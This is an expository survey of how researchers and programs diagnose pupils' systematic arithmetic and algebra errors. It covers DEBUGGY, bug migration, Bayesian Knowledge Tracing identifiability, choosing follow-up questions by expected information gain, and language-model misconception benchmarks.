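Brown and Burton's 1978 study covered about 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items, roughly 15 items per pupil. VanLehn's 1983 report gives a full breakdown for DEBUGGY. In the main study, 1,013 American pupils took a subtraction test, usually of twenty items, between the middle of second grade and the end of fourth, when their schools taught subtraction. A smaller study produced 134 papers from pupils who took two closely matched tests on consecutive days, and VanLehn also analysed these by hand.

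| Result | DEBUGGY, 1,013 pupils | DEBUGGY, 134 papers | By hand, same 134 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98 (10%) | 14 (10%) | 14 (10%) |
| Slips only | 198 (20%) | 41 (31%) | 61 (46%) |
| One or more stable bugs | 340 (34%) | 35 (26%) | 34 (25%) |
| Switches between bugs | not detectable | not detectable | 14 (10%) |
| Unexplained | 377 (37%) | 44 (33%) | 11 (8%) |

In the main study, DEBUGGY classified about three in ten pupils as able to subtract, found bugs in another third, and could not explain the answers of the rest.

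The hand analysis suggests that DEBUGGY's failures had causes other than bugs missing from its library. It left only 11 papers unexplained, compared with DEBUGGY's 44, but found bugs in almost exactly as many papers as DEBUGGY did. Nearly all the difference came from pupils who knew how to subtract but slipped a lot, and from pupils who switched from one bug to another during the test, which DEBUGGY couldn't detect. VanLehn names excessive slips as the main reason for DEBUGGY's failures. Seven or eight slips in twenty answers can make it impossible to tell whether a pupil has a bug.

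The comparison isn't entirely fair to DEBUGGY. Each problem on one test had a very similar problem on the other, so a human analyst could check whether an odd answer recurred. The program would have needed more such repetition within a single test to locate slips in the same way. VanLehn also concedes that people can see what they hope to see. He had an interest in finding the bugs his theory predicted, so he used DEBUGGY's diagnoses, which were free of that bias, to define when a bug had occurred.

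The human analysts could not explain some papers either. Most of the eleven were too short to show which of several explanations was right. A few pupils seemed to have struggled through the first part of the test and then given up, finishing with whatever faulty procedure was easiest. Several appeared to have copied from a neighbour. A matching program could attribute the neighbour's bug to a pupil who copied, since the answers would fit that bug digit by digit.

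The library did have gaps, though. By the end of the main study it held 103 bugs, and VanLehn and two other analysts had gone through the tests so thoroughly that they were confident few bugs remained to be found. VanLehn then added 44 bugs that his model of learning had produced and ran DEBUGGY on the papers again. Six of the 44 turned up, two of them on seven papers each. One of these was a variant of smaller-from-larger in which the pupil borrows correctly only under certain conditions. Three experts had looked at those papers without recognising the pattern. Brown and colleagues admit that they too thought the work of the boy who wrote down only the carry digit was erratic until they found his bug. When an observer finds no pattern in someone's mistakes, the list of candidate bugs may be incomplete, so the person isn't necessarily erratic.

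The proportions also shift with age. More than half of pupils early in third grade had bugs, compared with about a quarter late in the year, because the younger pupils had not yet reached many of the lessons and had to improvise. No single percentage therefore describes how well DEBUGGY works, since the same program will find more slips and fewer bugs when the test is given to older children.

*The Trouble With Error Patterns*, a study of subtraction diagnosis, puts the failure rate of such systems higher, at about half of the children they analyse. The difference may come from which pupils are counted. If we exclude pupils whose papers were perfect or showed only slips, DEBUGGY failed on 377 of the remaining 717 in VanLehn's main study, or 53%.

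The same study's more basic objection is that these systems use only children's answers. It compared diagnosis from a subtraction test with a clinical approach that draws on other measures of what a child knows about mathematics, found the two unrelated, and concluded that the clinical approach is better. The result fits VanLehn's view of written arithmetic as symbol-shuffling, but it doesn't show that error patterns are a poor guide to the routine a child follows. A teacher still needs to know that routine to predict what a pupil will write for 50 − 23, but has to check separately whether the pupil understands place value.

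Seeing more of the pupil's work would help with both slips and combinations. VanLehn ranks diagnostic programs by how much of the pupil's activity they can observe, and considers this the most important difference between them. DEBUGGY has only final answers, the least informative kind of record. Multiple bugs are much easier to diagnose with a program that can follow each step of a solution, because each faulty step usually shows one bug in isolation. The designers of such a program must either build an interface that makes pupils reveal their steps or assume that pupils took no step the program missed.

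### Diagnosis by language model

A language model can attempt a diagnosis without running any procedures. The researcher gives the model a wrong answer and a list of misconceptions described in words, and asks which one explains the error. Nobody has to turn the misconceptions into programs, so the list can include mistakes that are easier to describe than to program.

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a benchmark that Otero and colleagues published in 2025. The benchmark contains 220 examples of 55 misconceptions in school algebra, which educators had validated. "Misconception" here covers wrong facts and faulty procedures as well as false beliefs. The model had to pick one of the 55, so random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B did best, with a score of 0.545, or 120 of the 220 examples.

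Lee and colleagues tried five ways of prompting the model. In the simplest, zero-shot, they gave it no worked examples. In the other four, they gave it five examples, asked it to reason step by step with a scoring guide, searched for relevant material and added it to the question, or used "generate, retrieve and rerank", a method from Mitton and colleagues.

Generate, retrieve and rerank splits the diagnosis into three steps. For the pupil who solves 2(x + 4) = 14 and gets x = 5, the language model first writes its own explanation, perhaps that the pupil multiplied only the first term in the bracket. A separate program then compares this explanation with the descriptions on the list. It turns each text into a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the closest entries. Finally, the language model compares these entries with the pupil's work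 and ranks them, and the top one becomes the diagnosis.

The shortlist resembles DEBUGGY's and carries a similar risk. If the first explanation is wrong, the search may miss the right entry, and reranking can't recover it. But DEBUGGY compares the answers that candidates predict, whereas the retrieval step compares descriptions, and similar descriptions can predict different answers. "Writes the lower digit when the upper one is zero" and "writes zero when the upper one is zero" are worded almost identically, but on 50 − 23 the first gives 33 and the second gives 30. "Takes the smaller digit from the larger" also gives 33, though its wording is quite different. Whether the final ranking catches such cases depends on whether the model works out what each candidate would lead the pupil to write.

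The method gave the best score for four of the five models and raised the average from 0.34 with the zero-shot question to 0.39. The weakest model, Mistral-7B, gained the most, going from 0.077 to 0.255. Most of that gain may have little to do with retrieval, since showing the model five examples raised its score to 0.241. The method did not help the strongest model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 0.518 with it. Qwen3.5-9B got six fewer of the 220 test examples right with the method than without it, which is too small a difference to count as harm.

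Across the benchmark, the models did best on faulty procedures and worst on conceptual misconceptions. This would make sense if faulty procedures produce more distinctive answers than false beliefs do.

The score of 0.545 is not comparable with DEBUGGY's record. DEBUGGY's figures count the test papers for which it found an explanation, with no independent check that the explanation was right, while the benchmark counts agreement with a known label. DEBUGGY also used a whole test for each diagnosis and could leave a test undiagnosed. The benchmark task is easier than classroom diagnosis in one important respect, because the right diagnosis is always among the 55 options.

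The figure of 0.545 also does not measure what language models in general can do, because all five models tested are small. Lee and colleagues used two stronger commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, as tutors and judges but did not give them the diagnosis test. A frontier model has far more capacity than any of the five and could score very differently.

### Noticing an error and naming its cause

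An observer can tell that 50 − 23 = 33 is wrong just by doing the subtraction, without knowing anything about the pupil. Naming the cause requires knowing which faulty procedures lead to 33. At least two do, so an observer can be certain that the answer is wrong without knowing which procedure produced it. An observer can also identify a faulty procedure when the current answer is right. A pupil who writes 54 for 79 − 25 has made no visible error, but earlier answers show that the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger, and would have done so here too if the units digits had been swapped.

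Brown and colleagues chose arithmetic for their examples partly because it makes this difference plain. Almost any adult can add two numbers, but many would fail to find the rule behind a page of a child's wrong additions.

Lee and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. For noticing errors, they used 2,262 examples from MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues in which about three-quarters of the responses were correct. The scores in the second column below are macro F1, which averages performance over the possible verdicts so that a model can't do well by always giving the most common one. For these scores, the models received only the final response.

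| Model | Noticing errors | Naming the cause, zero-shot | Naming the cause, generate–retrieve–rerank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.492 | 0.077 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.359 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 0.545 | 0.518 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 0.291 | 0.332 |
| Phi-4 | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

Of the five models, the one that was best at detecting errors was worst at identifying their causes, while the one that was worst at detecting errors ranked second at identifying causes. A developer therefore can't choose a diagnostic model by its score at detecting mistakes. Five models are too few to show that one ability comes at the expense of the other, and the two tests used different material.

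None of the five models was good at spotting mistakes. Calling every MathDial response correct would have been right about 75% of the time, while the most accurate model was right 63% of the time. Giving the models the whole conversation instead of only the last response made them more likely to call a response incorrect. On average, the share of MathDial responses they labelled incorrect rose from 56% to 80%, and the share of correct responses they recognised as correct fell from 44% to 20%. The change therefore seemed to help on two other collections, where every response was wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 86% on one of these, but fell from 51% to 32% on MathDial.

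## Choosing questions that tell rival explanations apart

A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger answers 33 to 50 − 23. So does a pupil who copies the lower digit when the upper one is zero, a bug written 0 − N = N. The observer can't tell from that answer alone which bug produced it, and has to ask another question. Many of the available questions would not help.

### Ties that another question can break

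Two explanations are observationally equivalent on a set of questions if they give the same probability to every possible answer to those questions. In the notation of Bayes' rule, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equivalent on a set $S$ when

$$P(a \mid h_1, s) = P(a \mid h_2, s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S \text{ and every answer } a.$$

If we divide Bayes' rule for one explanation by Bayes' rule for the other, we get

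$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid a, s)}{P(h_2 \mid a, s)} = \frac{P(a \mid h_1, s)}{P(a \mid h_2, s)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

When the two are equivalent, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the answer doesn't change the odds. An explanation is identifiable from a given kind of data if no rival is equivalent to it on all the data of that kind that anyone could collect.

The two bugs give the same answer to 50 − 23 but different answers to 81 − 38, so the second sum can tell them apart. No sum can distinguish the borrow-from-zero bug from ACM's version of it, which reaches the 9 in two steps, because their final answers are always the same. A teacher would have to look at the crossings-out to learn which one the pupil follows. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals describes this second kind of ambiguity, since it holds even for a complete record of behaviour.

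When two explanations predict the same answer, their prior frequencies can make one more probable without settling which is right. Langley and colleagues give frequencies of 124 for smaller-from-larger and 40 for 0 − N = N. If these are the only candidates, their prior probabilities are 76% and 24%. Both predict 33 for 50 − 23, so that answer leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Now suppose the teacher asks 81 − 38. Smaller-from-larger gives 57. The other bug has no zero to act on, so that pupil borrows normally and gets 43. If the answer is 43, then with the same chances as before (95% for following the procedure, 0.5% for a particular slip), the odds in favour of 0 − N = N are

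$$(40 \times 0.95) : (124 \times 0.005) = 38 : 0.62,$$

or about 61 to 1, which puts it at 98%. If the answer is 57, smaller-from-larger rises to 99.8%.

But 43 is also the right answer, so the pupil may know how to subtract and have slipped on 50 − 23. If we add correct subtraction to the list of explanations, at the earlier prior odds of 3.4 to 1 over smaller-from-larger, the probability of 0 − N = N drops from 98% to 93%, and correct subtraction gets 5%. A three-digit question such as 530 − 274 would have avoided this ambiguity, because smaller-from-larger gives 344, 0 − N = N gives 264 and correct subtraction gives 256.

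### Choosing the next question

Expected information gain puts a number on how useful a question is likely to be. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_h P(h) \log_2 P(h)$$

Entropy is zero when the observer is certain and one bit when two explanations are equally likely. For each question $s$ under consideration, the observer works out how probable each answer is, and how much uncertainty would remain after it. The expected gain is the current entropy minus the average of what would remain:

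$$\text{EIG}(s) = H - \sum_a P(a \mid s)\, H(\text{after } a)$$

After the pupil writes 33 for 50 − 23, the entropy over the three candidates is 0.89 bits. The table compares four possible next questions.

| Next sum | Smaller from larger | 0 − N = N | Correct | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 − 25 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 60 − 24 | 44 | 44 | 36 | 0.08 |
| 81 − 38 | 57 | 43 | 43 | 0.74 |
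| 530 − 274 | 344 | 264 | 256 | 0.80 |

Another sum like the first would add little information, because it would only check whether 33 was a slip. The three-digit sum is the best of the four questions. The sum 81 − 38 is nearly as good, because correct subtraction already has a probability of only about 1%, so separating it from the other explanations gains little. No question provides the full 0.89 bits, because the pupil might slip again.

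A teacher who hands out a printed test has to choose all the questions in advance, ideally so that each diagnosis produces a different sequence of answers. VanLehn writes that it is very difficult to find a short test that does this. One likely reason is that BUGGY has roughly 3,000 diagnoses, each a bug or a pair of bugs, so the test has to distinguish about 4.5 million pairs of diagnoses.

A program that chooses each question after seeing the last answer has an easier task, because it needs to separate only the diagnoses that fit the answers so far. IDEBUGGY, an interactive version of DEBUGGY, tries to construct a subtraction problem for which each remaining diagnosis predicts a different answer. Sometimes no such problem exists, so the program searches for a limited time and then uses the best one it has found. Even with this limit, pupils using 1980s computers sometimes had to wait too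 long for the next problem. However, VanLehn reports that the program could reach an accurate diagnosis with many fewer questions than a fixed test.

People who write diagnostic questions by hand have a simpler rule, that a pupil who holds a key misconception should not be able to get the question right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) takes this rule from Barton. It is good for detecting that a pupil has a bug, but not for working out which one. The sum 50 − 23 satisfies the rule for both of our bugs but can't tell them apart. A pupil with the 0 − N = N bug gets 81 − 38 right, so that sum breaks the rule, yet it separates the two bugs very well.

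### Colliding mistakes in algebra

The same kind of tie occurs in algebra, where Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, call it an algebraic collision. Their first example is a pupil who answers −4 to (−2)². The pupil may have squared the 2 and kept the minus sign outside, or may have multiplied −2 by 2 because they confuse powers with multiplication. The obvious follow-up, (−2)³, creates a new tie, because keeping the sign outside gives −8, which is also the right answer. A better follow-up is (−3)², where correct working gives 9, the sign error gives −9 and the multiplication error gives −6.

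Their equations with fractions show how easily a textbook exercise can have this fault. Consider

$$\frac{2x - 1}{3} - 1 = \frac{x + 2}{3},$$

whose solution is $x = 6$. A pupil who multiplies through by 3 but forgets to multiply the lone 1 gets $x = 4$. So does a pupil who multiplies correctly but turns the −1 in the numerator into +1. Of 54 equations of this form with small whole numbers, 12 have the same collision. Changing the lone 1 to a 2 removes it: the right answer becomes 9, the two errors give 5 and 7, and a pupil who makes both gets 3.

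Xu and Yu prove a limit on diagnosis from a fixed set of answers. If the most probable explanation has probability $\pi_{\max}$ given the question and the answer, then any method that uses only these will be wrong at least $1 - \pi_{\max}$ of the time. For the pupil who wrote 33, with two bugs at 76% and 24%, the best possible method is wrong 24% of the time. The limit applies to teachers, matching programs and language models.

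This limit also applies to a language model that reasons at length before it answers. If the model has only the question and the pupil's answer, its reasoning can't add information about the pupil. But a model may be well short of the limit, and could get closer by working out what each candidate mistake would produce. To pass the limit, it needs something new from the pupil, such as earlier work, written steps or another answer.

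Xu and Yu propose keeping a set of surviving explanations instead of forcing a single diagnosis. They use conformal prediction, a general method for attaching a guarantee to a model's guesses. It requires past answers whose true explanations are known. The method scores how badly each true explanation seemed to fit its answer and uses these scores to set a cutoff. With 99 past answers and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new answer, every explanation that scores at or below the cutoff stays in the set.

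The set will then contain the true explanation at least 90% of the time, provided the new pupils resemble the earlier ones in the statistical sense the proof requires. This figure is an average over a topic, so a set with only one explanation doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The method also requires knowing the true explanations for the past answers, which a single wrong answer often doesn't reveal.

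If one explanation survives, the tutoring program treats it as a tentative diagnosis and checks it. If none survives, the program asks for more information or calls in a teacher. If several survive, it looks for a follow-up question by changing one number in the original problem. It computes the answer that each surviving explanation would give, along with the correct answer, and discards any question for which two of these answers match. From the rest, it picks the question with the highest expected information gain after subtracting a penalty for difficulty. Under Xu and Yu's simple model of slips, every question that separates all the surviving explanations has the same expected gain, so in practice the program picks the least difficult one. If the pupil's reply matches none of the predicted answers, the program makes no diagnosis and asks for help.

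This method is still a design. Xu and Yu report no measured accuracy for it because they withdrew their results tables after finding that their script had filled them with fixed numbers. Their data on 186 pupils were synthetic, and the classroom study is only planned. One result that still holds is a count from a public dataset by Eedi, a company that runs an online mathematics service. Of the dataset's 2,258 narrowly defined skills, 2,118 (94%) are linked to at least two misconceptions. A tutor will therefore usually have more than one candidate to consider, but the count doesn't show how often two candidates lead to the same wrong answer. Xu and Yu also compared their 28 faulty rules with the Eedi misconceptions they had paired them with, and only seven matched. If pupils follow different rules, a question that separates these 28 perfectly is of little use.

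### When the averages agree

Many tutoring programs don't try to name a bug. They estimate the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill, so that they can decide when to move on. The standard method is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It treats a pupil as either knowing a skill or not, and describes each skill with four numbers:

- $K_0$, the probability that a pupil knows the skill at the start
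- $T$, the probability that a pupil who doesn't know it learns it from one round of practice
- $G$, the probability that a pupil who doesn't know it guesses correctly
- $S$, the probability that a pupil who knows it slips

After $n$ rounds of practice, the share of pupils who still don't know the skill is $(1 - K_0)(1 - T)^n$. Pupils who know it are right with probability $1 - S$, and those who don't are right with probability $G$. The share of right answers is therefore

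$$P(\text{correct after } n \text{ rounds}) = 1 - S - (1 - S - G)(1 - K_0)(1 - T)^n.$$

Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, pointed out that very different values of these numbers can produce the same curve. Their three examples have the same slip and learning rates, and differ only in how much pupils know at the start and how often they guess.

| | No guessing | 30% guessing | 53% guessing |
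|---|---|---|---|
| Know the skill at the start ($K_0$) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess correctly ($G$) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Learn per round ($T$) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slip ($S$) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right answers at the start | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Right answers after 10 rounds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Know the skill after 10 rounds | 85% | 78% | 65% |

van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, derived the formula and used it to explain the coincidence. $G$ and $K_0$ enter the curve only through the product $(1 - S - G)(1 - K_0)$, which is about 0.42 in all three columns. If pupils guess more, the same curve results as long as fewer of them knew the skill to begin with.

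The choice between the columns matters because a tutor acts on its estimate of what the pupil knows. Beck and Chang calculate that, to reach a 95% chance of knowing the skill, pupils need 24 rounds of practice with the values in the first column and 32 with those in the last. (The formula gives 21 and 29, but the gap is the same.) Which values the tutor uses could depend only on how the fitting software searches.

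Their remedy was to start the fitting from prior beliefs about plausible values. They tested it on data from 360 children who used the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud, and treated each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. The fit without priors implied that a child would need 5,306 encounters with "Rome" to learn it, and 22,313 with "twist". With priors, the figures were 16 and 15. Predictions of the children's performance hardly changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score on unseen data rose from 0.614 to 0.620. Someone who compared only the predictions would have had little reason to reject the fit without priors, despite its absurd estimates of how long children take to learn a word.

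Beck and Chang concluded that no amount of performance data alone can determine the model. Later work showed that this conclusion is too strong. The curve gives only the share of pupils who are right at each step, not how each pupil's answers are related. Under all three sets of numbers, 53% of pupils should get the first question right and 57% or 58% the second. But the share who get both right should be 51% with no guessing, 39% with 30% guessing and 31% with 53% guessing. If nobody guesses, the pupils who get the first question right are the ones who know the skill, and nearly all of them will get the second right too.

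Van de Sande therefore found that all four numbers matter once the fit uses each pupil's own sequence of answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showed that the model is identifiable under mild conditions. Researchers didn't need new questions to tell the rival explanations apart, because the evidence was already in the pupils' answers and had been lost through averaging.

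Doroudi and Brunskill think people had confused identifiability with another problem, in which the best-fitting parameter values contradict their intended meaning. For example, a fit may imply that pupils who don't know a skill are more likely to answer correctly than those who do. Doroudi and Brunskill show that this can happen when pupils don't learn the way the model assumes, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

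One response is to forbid such values. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, require that a right answer never lower the estimate of what a pupil knows and that a wrong answer never raise it. The 53% column fails this test. A pupil there starts with a 1% chance of knowing the skill. A wrong answer cuts that to 0.1%, but the model then adds the 10% chance of having learned from the attempt, so the estimate rises to about 10%. The column with no guessing fails too, because they don't allow a guess rate of exactly zero. Only the middle column passes, though many other combinations on the same curve would too. The rule about wrong answers is also debatable, since a pupil may well know more after a mistake that someone has just corrected.

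*StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) still describes identifiability as a well-known issue with the model and recommends informative priors, much as Beck and Chang did. This is compatible with Doroudi and Brunskill's proof, which is about what the model's predictions determine in principle. With a few short sequences of answers, quite different parameter values can still fit almost equally well.

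*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports that the parameters of a model that includes forgetting can be recovered exactly from a designed schedule of questions but not from ordinary observational data. This could happen because, for example, if a pupil always practises a skill on consecutive days, the record contains little information about how much they would forget over a month's break.

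### Looking past the final answer

If two procedures give the same answer to every sum, no choice of sum can tell them apart, so the observer needs a different kind of evidence. VanLehn sorts evidence into three levels, each of which includes the ones below it. The lowest is the final answer. The next adds the visible intermediate steps, such as the lines of working in an equation. The highest adds an approximation to the pupil's mental states, which a program can get by asking enough questions or having the pupil think aloud.

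VanLehn illustrates the levels with three systems for teaching programming. PROUST received only the first complete program each student submitted. Spade, which was never finished, would have received every edit as the student made it. The Lisp Tutor let students choose their next goal and strategy from menus, as well as their code, so it could follow decisions that don't appear in the program itself.

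Intermediate steps often distinguish between explanations that predict the same wrong answer. Of the two pupils who get $x = 4$ in the equation with fractions, one first writes $2x - 1 - 1 = x + 2$ and the other writes $2x + 1 - 3 = x + 2$. A tutor who sees that line needs no follow-up question. *MalruleLib* (2026) uses this by pairing faulty rules that a computer can run with the steps they produce, as well as the wrong answers.

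A record of the steps also shows how a pupil reached a score. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes a task in which invented learners all score 3 out of 10 in the same algebra session. Leo fails one problem five times and changes nothing after opening a hint. Tom corrects himself and has improved from 0 to 3 on the same items. Chen and colleagues' answer is to intervene with Leo and leave Tom alone, which a tutor could not work out from their identical scores.

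A pupil's written steps don't always show which mistake the pupil is making. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger and one who copies the digit under a zero would write exactly the same thing for 50 − 23, because neither borrows and so neither crosses anything out. But if the teacher asks where the 3 in the units column came from, the first might say "3 take away 0" and the second "there was nothing there, so I wrote the 3".

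Evidence about mental states makes the inference simpler but creates other problems. With menus like the Lisp Tutor's, a program can list every rule that could apply next and find the one that matches the student's choice. VanLehn notes that a student who guesses the right step will get credit for knowing the rule, and that the program needs a way to handle a step that matches no rule. The menus might also change how students think.

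Pupils' own explanations are easier to collect, but they tend to be brief. They averaged 16 words in the data behind *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which looked for misconceptions behind correct answers, where the answer itself gives no sign of a problem. Classifiers trained for the task missed more than 40% of these misconceptions. Reasoning models missed fewer, but raised too many false alarms to be practical on their own in a classroom, where most correct answers have no misconception behind them. When an explanation could be read either way, the study proposes recording the doubt and asking the pupil another question.

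## Checking whether the mistake is stable

A diagnosis made from one test is also a prediction about the next one. Suppose a pupil answers 577 to 904 − 237 on Monday, and the rest of the test shows the borrow-across-zero bug, in which the pupil skips the zero and borrows from the 9. On Wednesday, with no subtraction lesson in between, the same pupil answers 677 to the same problem. Monday's diagnosis may have fitted all of Monday's answers, but a tutor who relied on it would have expected 577 again.

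VanLehn reports that bugs appear and disappear over short periods, often with no teaching in between and sometimes in the middle of a test. When one bug replaces another, he calls it bug migration. The researchers had expected students' bugs to persist until someone removed them, as bugs in a computer program do. Brown and VanLehn write that this metaphor had blinded them, and that they first reacted to signs of migration with "shock and disbelief".

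### Testing the same pupils again

VanLehn reported in 1982 that pupils who showed one bug throughout a test often had the same bug two days later, and a few had the same bug on tests six months apart. Other pupils switched bugs partway through a test, which is one reason DEBUGGY left so many papers unexplained.

VanLehn also gives figures by school grade from one study. The third row below is what remains after subtracting the first two.

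| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 19% | 39% | 60% |
| Stable bugs | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Neither | 32% | 34% | 27% |

He attributes the fall in stable bugs to the number of older children who know the correct method. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share with a stable bug also fell among pupils who were not free of bugs, from 60% in third grade to about a third in fifth. A teacher of older pupils therefore has less reason to expect this week's pattern of errors to hold next week. Each grade was a different group of children, so the figures don't show how any one child's bug changed.

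Brown and VanLehn advise against spreading a single diagnosis over several sessions, because the bug may change between them, and no single bug would then explain the combined answers. So each session needs enough sums to support a diagnosis by itself. Two similar sums in one test show whether the pupil is consistent that day, and a second full test later shows whether the bug has lasted.

### One gap, several bugs

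Repair Theory, which derives bugs from the steps pupils improvise when they get stuck, offers an explanation of Monday's and Wednesday's answers. The pupil has never learned how to borrow when the next digit is a zero, so on 904 − 237 the pupil gets stuck trying to take one from the 0. The pupil has the same gap in knowledge on both days but improvises a different repair each time.

| Procedure | What the pupil does about the zero | Answer to 904 − 237 |
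|---|---|---|
| Borrow across zero | Takes the one from the 9 instead | 577 |
| Stops borrow at zero | Takes the one from nowhere | 677 |
| Borrow from zero | Changes the 0 to 9 and borrows from nothing beyond it | 767 |
| Correct | Borrows from the 9, leaving 8, and changes the 0 to 9 | 667 |

Brown and VanLehn predict that the first bug can turn into the second but not into the third. A pupil with the borrow-from-zero bug probably isn't stuck, because they have a rule for zeros, though an incomplete one. In general, two bugs should replace each other only if they are different repairs to the same impasse. Brown and VanLehn had only anecdotes to support this prediction when they made it in 1980, and VanLehn later found the migrations.

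His most detailed example is a single pupil's test paper. The pupils in his sample used textbooks that introduced borrowing with two-column sums, such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one along and the leftmost one. A pupil who remembers both descriptions will get stuck on 365 − 109, where no column fits both. If the pupil doesn't take one from any column, the answer is 266. Ignoring "leftmost" gives 256, which is right, and ignoring "next" gives 166.

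This pupil did all three. On problems D, E and G, the pupil added the ten but took nothing from any other column. On H and I, the pupil borrowed correctly. On K, M, N, P, Q, R and S, the pupil borrowed from the leftmost column. The fit is imperfect, because VanLehn also has to assume slips on four problems and a second impasse on problem R. But a program that looks for a single bug could match at most seven of the twelve answers, and might well classify the pupil as erratic.

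An observer who concluded from the last seven problems that the pupil always borrows from the leftmost column would predict 166 for 365 − 109 next time. An observer who had inferred the gap would predict 166, 256 or 266. This prediction is less exact but more likely to hold next week, and it still rules out many answers, including 264, which comes from taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The gap also implies that the pupil will get 65 − 19 and 365 − 190 right whichever repair they favour, because each sum has only one column to borrow from. A retest should include a few sums like these. If the pupil starts getting them wrong, a change of repair can no longer fully explain the errors.

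### Why some bugs last

If a repair only gets the pupil past the current sum without changing the procedure, migration is easy to explain but stability is not. A pupil who picked at random among three repairs each time would pick the same one at ten impasses in a row in only about one in 20,000 tests.

Brown and VanLehn's first answer was that pupils differ in how long they remember a repair. A pupil who remembers it only until the end of the test will have the same bug throughout it, but may have a related bug on the next test. A pupil who commits it to long-term memory will have the same bug months later. A pupil who improvises each time will switch between related bugs within a test, a behavior they call tinkering. They had informal evidence of all three patterns.

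Some stable bugs involve two different impasses with a different repair at each, so pupils with these bugs must know at least two repairs. The simpler explanation VanLehn considered, that some pupils always use the same repair because they know only one, therefore can't account for these bugs. He also came to doubt that pupils store repairs separately from the rest of the procedure. A stored repair would have to be general enough to work on other sums, which makes it look much like an ordinary rule.

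He therefore proposed that pupils learn from their own improvised working as they do from a teacher's examples. Someone who has borrowed from the leftmost column several times may conclude that this is how to borrow. The next lesson, on three-column sums, would have taught them to drop "leftmost" from their description of the column to borrow from, but after practising their own mistake they keep "leftmost" and drop "next". If VanLehn is right, testing pupils between the two lessons to check whether a mistake is stable could turn a passing improvisation into a lasting bug. He presented this account as mostly speculation and had not yet built it into a simulation.

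### Inconsistency in algebra

Mistakes may be more stable in arithmetic than in algebra. Sleeman (1984), in *Mis-generalization*, reported that pupils used several different methods on algebra tasks of the same type. Payne and Squibb (1990) found that pupils applied mal-rules inconsistently, and that few of the rules recurred from one school to another.

If a pupil follows a mal-rule on only some of the problems where it applies, the rule does not meet Brown and VanLehn's standard for a bug, which must reproduce the pupil's answers on a whole test. If mal-rules differ between schools, a library compiled in one school will have gaps in the next, and its frequency counts will be poor priors there. Retesting the same pupil helps with inconsistent use of a rule, but not with differences between schools.

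One reply is that a deeper model could explain the inconsistency. *Error Modeling in the ACT-R Production System* (Lebière, Anderson and Reder) models people who solve simple linear equations while holding a string of digits in memory. In the simulation, a person who can't recall an item before a time limit leaves something out. So someone whose knowledge of algebra hasn't changed could solve an equation when they have little else to remember, but fail on a similar one when they have more. A mal-rule might then come and go because the memory load varies, even though the underlying weakness is stable.

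The objection is that a model with enough hidden parts can fit any set of answers. For this reason, Brown and VanLehn rejected an extension that would have doubled their coverage. They were not always this strict with the theory. They expected pupils to pause while working out a repair, which would help distinguish tinkering from slips, and they had equipment built to record the timing. But they wrote that the theory would survive if no pauses appeared, because the more likely explanation would be that repairs take no extra time.

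VanLehn later complained that researchers often had to accept or reject computer models of thinking as a whole, because they couldn't tell which assumptions accounted for a model's success. He thought a theorist should defend each assumption separately against the alternatives.

Probabilities provide another check, because the more answers a model allows, the less probability each one gets. Suppose a pupil reaches the same impasse ten times, and six answers fit one repair while four fit another. The table gives the approximate likelihood of this record, and of one in which all ten answers fit the same repair, assuming the same chances of a slip as before.

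| Explanation | Six of one, four of another | All ten the same |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed bug, with slips | 0.0000000005 | 0.6 |
| Random choice among 3 repairs | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Random choice among 20 repairs | 0.00000000000006 | 0.00000000000006 |

Random choice among three repairs explains the mixed record about 22,000 times better than a fixed bug does, but it explains the consistent record about 59,000 times worse. With twenty repairs, it explains both records worse than the fixed bug does. A more flexible model can therefore do worse than a simpler one, but the comparison is valid only if the researcher chooses the repairs and their probabilities before looking at the answers, rather than adding repairs afterwards to suit each pupil.

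### Telling slips, switches and learning apart

When a pupil's next answer contradicts the diagnosis, the pupil may have slipped, switched to another bug or learned something. The observer may also have worked out the prediction wrongly. *MalruleLib* isolates this last possibility because its wrong answers come from programs that always follow the same faulty rule. Three language models with 70 to 120 billion parameters solved 68.5% of the problems correctly. After seeing an example of a misconception, they correctly predicted the answer it would produce on a different kind of problem only 49.3% of the time. Describing the misconception in words did not help, and they scored 47.5%. Much of their difficulty must therefore have been in carrying out the faulty rule. A tutor who relied on such predictions would sometimes think a consistent pupil had changed.

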